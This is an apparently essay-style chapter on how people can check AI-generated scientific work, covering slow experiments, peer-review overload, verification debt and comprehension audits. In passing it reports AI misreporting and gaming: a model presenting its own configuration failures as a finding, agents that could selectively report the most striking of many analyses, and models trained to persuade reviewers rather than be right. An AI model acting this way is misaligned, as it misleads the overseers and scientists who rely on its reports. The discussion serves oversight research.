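Sometimes it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof removes that assumption. Mathematicians can use those results without understanding the proof's 17 million lines, as long as they know exactly which theorem he proved. "Generalized Riemann hypothesis" can refer to several statements, and the release covers only ζ and Dirichlet L-functions, so results that assume the hypothesis for other functions are still conditional.

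Other purposes require understanding why the proof works. A number theorist who wants to extend it to those other functions needs to know which ideas made it succeed and where it used special properties of Dirichlet L-functions, and a kernel's verdict includes neither. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, they were still looking forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

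Cohn adds that people who ask a mathematical question without understanding the subject often ask the wrong one. An engineer might ask whether a method always reaches the best design and receive a formal proof that it does. If the proof assumes the method can run for unlimited time, the answer is correct but may be useless to her. A mathematician who understood the proof could tell her this and suggest asking how good the design will be after an hour.

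Understanding a proof also helps people catch a wrong statement. Anyone who reads the faulty twin prime proof will see that it consists of choosing p = 0, and will know that something is wrong with the theorem. Nobody can read 17 million lines that way, so people had to check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis by studying only its wording and definitions.

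## Laboratory and data-driven science: where checking is slow, partial or impossible

The nanoda kernel took 28 minutes to check Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No program can check in this way whether a gene variant doubles the risk of heart failure, because the answer depends on what happens to patients. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) explain that an AI working in mathematics can generate many candidate solutions and find out almost immediately, at negligible cost, which ones work, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

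The methods described so far all rely at some point on a quick check, such as a debate judge opening a file, a contractor running a program, or a cardiologist ruling out heart disease. In laboratory and data-driven science, that check may take a year of research.

### Slow experiments and growing backlogs

Suppose a laboratory can test 20 of an AI's hypotheses at a time and each test takes three months, which gives it 80 results a year. If 2% of the hypotheses are valid, the laboratory would need 28 years to find the 45 valid examples required to show that a filter wrongly rejects no more than 5% of valid hypotheses. It can still use a filter without those examples, but it won't know how many valid hypotheses the filter discards.

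Slow experiments also make it tempting to train AI on quicker feedback, such as scientists' opinions of its hypotheses. The AI may then learn to write hypotheses that scientists find convincing, as the models in the study by Wen and colleagues learned to write convincing answers.

Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British researchers about their use of AI. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) discusses the results with Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study. Of these researchers, 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter said that experiments or data collection held them back most, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The backlog matters little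 if most of the waiting hypotheses are poor. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, but his team did not assess their quality.

Researchers reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes, which is enough to read a paper or rerun some code but not to do most experiments. Little time spent checking could mean that the AI's work needed little checking, or that the researcher left most of it unchecked.

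### Tests that answer a different question

Some laboratory tests are fairly quick but don't settle the claim that matters. Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target. Many modern drugs work this way. Two outside firms made and tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Such tests take weeks and show whether a protein binds, but finding out whether it would help a patient would take clinical trials.

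You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, express this problem as an effective cost of checking,

C = c/κ,

where c is the cost of a test and κ, between 0 and 1, measures how decisive its result is. Suppose a proof takes an expert 60 days to check and the result is decisive, so κ is 1 and the effective cost is 60 days. An animal experiment that also takes 60 days but has a κ of 0.2 has an effective cost of 300 days. A computer simulation may take only two days, but if its κ is 0.01, its effective cost is 200.

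The formula can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If the drug affects mouse hearts differently from human ones, a hundred of these animal experiments wouldn't settle the question, although the formula seems to imply that five would.

Weak evidence limits what a debate can achieve. Suppose two AI systems narrow their dispute about the heart-failure paper to whether mice with the variant developed heart damage. The judge can look this up in a minute. But if she expects such damage 60% of the time when the variant is harmful to people and 30% of the time when it isn't, finding it should raise her confidence that the variant is harmful only from 50% to 67%. Similarly, with decomposition, people can answer every small question correctly and still not know whether the paper's conclusion is true if the answers support it only weakly.

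### Choices that a paper leaves out

The heart-failure analysis required many decisions, such as which early deaths to exclude, how to define heart failure, what to assume about missing doses and which hospitals to include. If each of these four has three reasonable options, there are 81 possible analyses. Even if the variant has no effect, about four of the 81 will probably show a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% threshold. An AI agent could run all 81 in an afternoon and report only the most striking result.

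The paper's fault is that it doesn't mention the 80 other analyses. A critic that reads the paper and reruns its code may find nothing wrong, because the reported analysis is reasonable. Splitting the paper into parts wouldn't help either, because each decision is defensible by itself.

An AI can also make such choices without intending to. In an article on agents in biology, Anthropic describes how an agent using genetic databases might mix records from two collections, treat partial genomes as complete, or miss relevant records because their labels are inconsistent. The resulting numbers may look normal.

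This problem may be easier to solve for AI systems than for human scientists. People rarely record every analysis they abandoned, but a computer can log every run automatically. An overseer could then check whether the doubled risk appears in most of the 81 results.

Scientists seem to want this kind of record. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. It groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Some worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. The sample is too small to show how common each concern is.

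### What nobody wrote down

Suppose two hospitals store blood samples overnight before testing them, which raises the readings for heart damage. The technicians know this and allow for it, but nobody has written it down. An AI critic can't learn it from the literature, and two AI debaters won't raise it because neither knows it. A panel of specialists might miss it too, unless someone thinks to ask a technician. More documents don't help with this kind of error, so overseers have to talk to the people who collected the data.

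Experts may also agree on every fact but disagree about whether a result matters. Some biologists value a new pattern in DNA because it suggests experiments, while others think it has little value until someone explains what it does. Neither view is an error, so there is no ground truth to compare them with. If researchers used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate reviewers' reliability, it could rate the smaller group as less reliable and give its opinions less weight. Testing reviewers with planted errors doesn't help either, because it measures whether they catch mistakes, and this disagreement isn't about a mistake.

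Laboratories still have to decide which hypotheses to test first. They may have to choose between one that is cheap to test but only slightly interesting and one that is expensive to test and probably wrong but would matter a great deal if true. Codreanu hopes AI can help score hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value, but people have to decide how much weight to give each criterion. About half of the researchers in his survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. An AI that learned to rank hypotheses from those researchers' choices might reinforce the preference for safer projects.

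### An enzyme system with no known function

Most of these difficulties arose in one case in September 2026. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced the first result from its new molecular biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and biologists first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

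*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed it. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to people.

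The agents processed 215.6 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. If that is roughly 160 million words, a person would need more than five working years to read it all at 250 words a minute. A person could read the nineteen reports, but they don't show how many real systems the agents overlooked. The second agent may also have missed some of the first one's mistakes, since both ran on the same model.

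The finding came from outside the main line of the search. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic calls the system ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and the repeats, and it occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. A filter that used only the scores might have missed it.

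| Question | How to check it | State of the evidence in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the repeats there? | Read the DNA | Yes, 3 to 21 copies |
| Does the virus's DNA produce separate short RNAs from them? | Laboratory tests | Yes |
| Is the enzyme active, and does it work on those RNAs? | More laboratory tests | Not yet shown |
| What does the system do? | Probably a long series of experiments | Unknown |
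| Was the pattern new? | Search the literature and ask specialists | Disputed |
| Does it count as a discovery? | Expert judgement | Disputed |

Anyone with the right software can confirm that the repeats exist. The later questions are harder, and Anthropic had not answered them when it made the announcement. It had reason to think the answers might be interesting, because only a handful of known systems share these features and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

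Some biologists were angry about the announcement. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports on a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. CRISPR's history partly supports both sides, since noticing the repeats was a necessary first step, but the pattern alone was not enough to work out how to edit genes.

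Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, which the company denies. If his team had not published the pattern, the agent's literature search could not have found it. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal records to confirm the company's denial.

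More AI critics would not have resolved these disputes. They could have rechecked the repeats, but the open questions depended on experiments, unpublished work, private records and disagreement about what counts as a discovery.

### Experts who grade AI research by hand

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results against the standards they apply to human colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*).

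The work scored 65%, but staff would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it, and somebody still had to find and fix each mistake. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the percentage in a finished report might have believed it. The mistake would have been hard to detect without looking at the failed runs and seeing that they had reached the limit.

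Epoch AI published results for newer models in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong (2026)). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and struggle to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so replacing the human graders with the same models is risky.

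Epoch AI's staff could make these judgements because they do the same work every day. Few overseers of AI-written science will have such experience with every part of a paper. The tests also come from one organisation and cover few tasks, so they may not represent laboratory science.

### Testing what an AI predicts

The history of science gives some grounds for optimism. Scientists have repeatedly discovered truths by testing the consequences of ideas they couldn't judge directly. In its September announcement, Anthropic mentions Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, which became the basis of PCR, a method for copying DNA. Researchers can see that PCR works without first settling every question about the enzyme.

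An overseer who can't follow an AI's reasoning could still test it by checking a random sample of its predictions. Suppose the AI predicts the results of 1,000 experiments that nobody has done yet, and a laboratory runs 50 of them, chosen at random. If 45 of those predictions are right, the AI's accuracy on all 1,000 is probably around 90%, with a standard error of about four percentage points. Checking the predictions requires only the results of the 50 experiments, so this approach can help when overseers lack knowledge as well as when they lack time.

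The sample has to be random, and the AI must not know which predictions the laboratory will test. The result applies only to predictions of the same kind. An AI that is right about which proteins bind within an hour may still be wrong about which patients will have heart failure in ten years. As with complementary labels, the average doesn't show which of the untested predictions are wrong.

Rewarding an AI for good outcomes also may not encourage it to explain its results or share what it knows. Similarly, a company can make a better drug and keep its methods secret. Peer review is supposed to reward scientists for sharing their work, but it can also reward them for making weak results look impressive. Much good science has come from people who cared about a problem, worked on it for years and reported their failures honestly. Overseers can't assume that an AI trained to impress reviewers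 will do the same.

Rewarding accurate forecasts of later outcomes can provide feedback sooner, much as investors can profit from a promising invention before it reaches the market. An AI could forecast whether the heart-failure result will hold up in another country, then update its forecast as evidence arrives. Someone still has to carry out enough of the studies to check the forecasts' accuracy.

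### More papers than reviewers can check

Scientific journals had trouble finding reviewers before AI could write whole papers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. To get three reviewers, an editor would have had to send about seven invitations in 2018 and 14 in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the total number of acceptances probably held steady but did not keep up with demand. In 2025, submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20%, to more than 4.2 million.

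Achim's economic model shows how making research easier could lead reviewers to withdraw. An editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good the researcher is. If an ambitious paper takes a weak researcher much longer than a strong one, few weak researchers will attempt it, so ambition is a useful sign of quality. AI makes such papers easier for everyone to produce, so ambition becomes a less reliable sign.

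The editor can respond by demanding even more ambitious papers, but these take longer to review. Eventually, separating strong work from weak would take more time than the reviewers have. She then has to treat the papers more alike, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak work. Achim assumes that reviewers offer less time when it contributes less to science, so the time available for review also starts to fall. Past a certain point, making research easier to produce stops adding to verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

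Cheaper research would not have this effect if the editor could see the quality of each paper. In this model, journals therefore have a good reason to use AI critics before human review, if the critics can tell sound papers from impressive ones. Achim also considers faster checking, as well as submission fees that depend on a paper's scope. Cheaper research could still benefit science as a whole, even if reviewers verified less of it, because researchers would save time and money.

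You and colleagues reach a similar warning by a simpler route. They define verification pressure as

Λ = RC/B,

where R is the number of claims that arrive each year, C is the effective cost of checking one, and B is the amount of checking that reviewers can do. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year, each needs 10 days of checking, and reviewers can supply 5,000 days. The pressure is 2, so they can check half of the papers. If AI doubles the number of papers, they can check only a quarter.

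Authors have less reason to be careful when a real check is unlikely. In this model, they put more effort into polish and less into getting the right answer, and under some conditions they stop trying to get it right at all. A journal's good reputation offers little protection, because it may date from a time when reviewers could keep up. You et al. therefore want AI to run code and look for errors. They oppose training it to imitate reviewers' scores, because that produces more verdicts without more checking.

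### Verification debt

Unchecked work causes more trouble once other work depends on it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term verification debt for the checking that remains to be done before anyone can rely on a result. An untested idea creates no debt as long as everyone treats it as untested, but it does once somebody uses it to support another claim or decision.

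For example, an AI might suggest that patients with missing records received the standard dose. This does no harm if nobody uses it. Once a statistician uses it to adjust an estimate of heart failure risk, it needs to be checked, and checking matters more if a hospital uses that estimate to decide who gets the drug. If the assumption turns out to be false, somebody has to find everything that depended on it.

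Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a shared map of each research project. It connects questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, and records who or what produced each one and whether anyone has checked it. Before an important decision, a named person must make sure colleagues have checked everything the decision depends on, or openly accept the remaining risk. AI agents could help maintain the map, but people would have to confirm it is right.

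Such a map would make it easier to notice that two results rely on the same assumption about doses. But testing the assumption would take just as long, and busy researchers could routinely accept the risk. The proposal is for people to check what the next important decision depends on, because checking everything would bring research to a halt.

### Losing the skills that checking requires

Reviewers need skills as well as time, and they usually acquire those skills by doing research themselves. AI now does some of that research for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with software developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse than the others at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average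 they did not finish significantly faster.

An overseer needs all three of these skills to check an AI's data analysis. The experiments show that people learned less while using AI, but they don't show that experienced scientists lose skills they already have. The evidence about experienced workers is weaker. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 people in knowledge-based jobs, in which those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show that AI caused the difference.

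One young biologist whom Ai2 interviewed deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. A laboratory could similarly have all its trainees analyse some datasets before they see the AI's analysis. This would take time, but the laboratory would later have more people who could check AI analyses.

### Making researchers explain the AI's work

Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing whether the people responsible for AI-produced work understand it. They designed these tests, called comprehension audits, for companies that build AI, where AI now writes most of the new code. They argue that AI may produce more work than human overseers can keep up with long before that work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

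An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it. The auditor then meets the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and know the main findings and the analysis well. The standard is lower for questions that nobody in the field can answer, such as why a large AI model behaves as it does.

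If the team fails, it has to stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until it can show the necessary understanding. Repeated failures would lead to stricter measures, including withdrawing earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully when they know an audit is possible, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully.

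The audits should be good at finding widespread neglect. Suppose a team doesn't understand 20 of its 100 pieces of work. An auditor who examines ten at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those 20. If there is only one such piece, the chance of picking it falls to 10%.

The heart-failure paper gives an idea of which errors an audit would catch in science. An auditor could ask why the code drops patients who died in the first month, how many other analyses the AI ran, and what it assumed about missing doses. A team that had simply approved the AI's work would probably struggle to answer. But familiarity with the analysis would be too low a standard for a scientific paper, because the most serious errors may be in the analysis itself.

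The team could also understand the paper perfectly and still be wrong. If two hospitals had stored their blood samples overnight and nobody on the team knew, no explanation would reveal it. Team members could ask an AI to prepare them for the meeting and then repeat a convincing but false explanation. Only an auditor who knew the subject well would notice, so audits would draw on the same limited supply of experts as peer review.

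Bodkin and colleagues require only that somebody on the team understands each important aspect. The geneticist could explain the patients' ancestry and the cardiologist could explain the doses, and the team would pass even if neither had noticed that ancestry and dose were connected. An auditor would be more likely to expose this error by asking each of them how the other's part could change the result.
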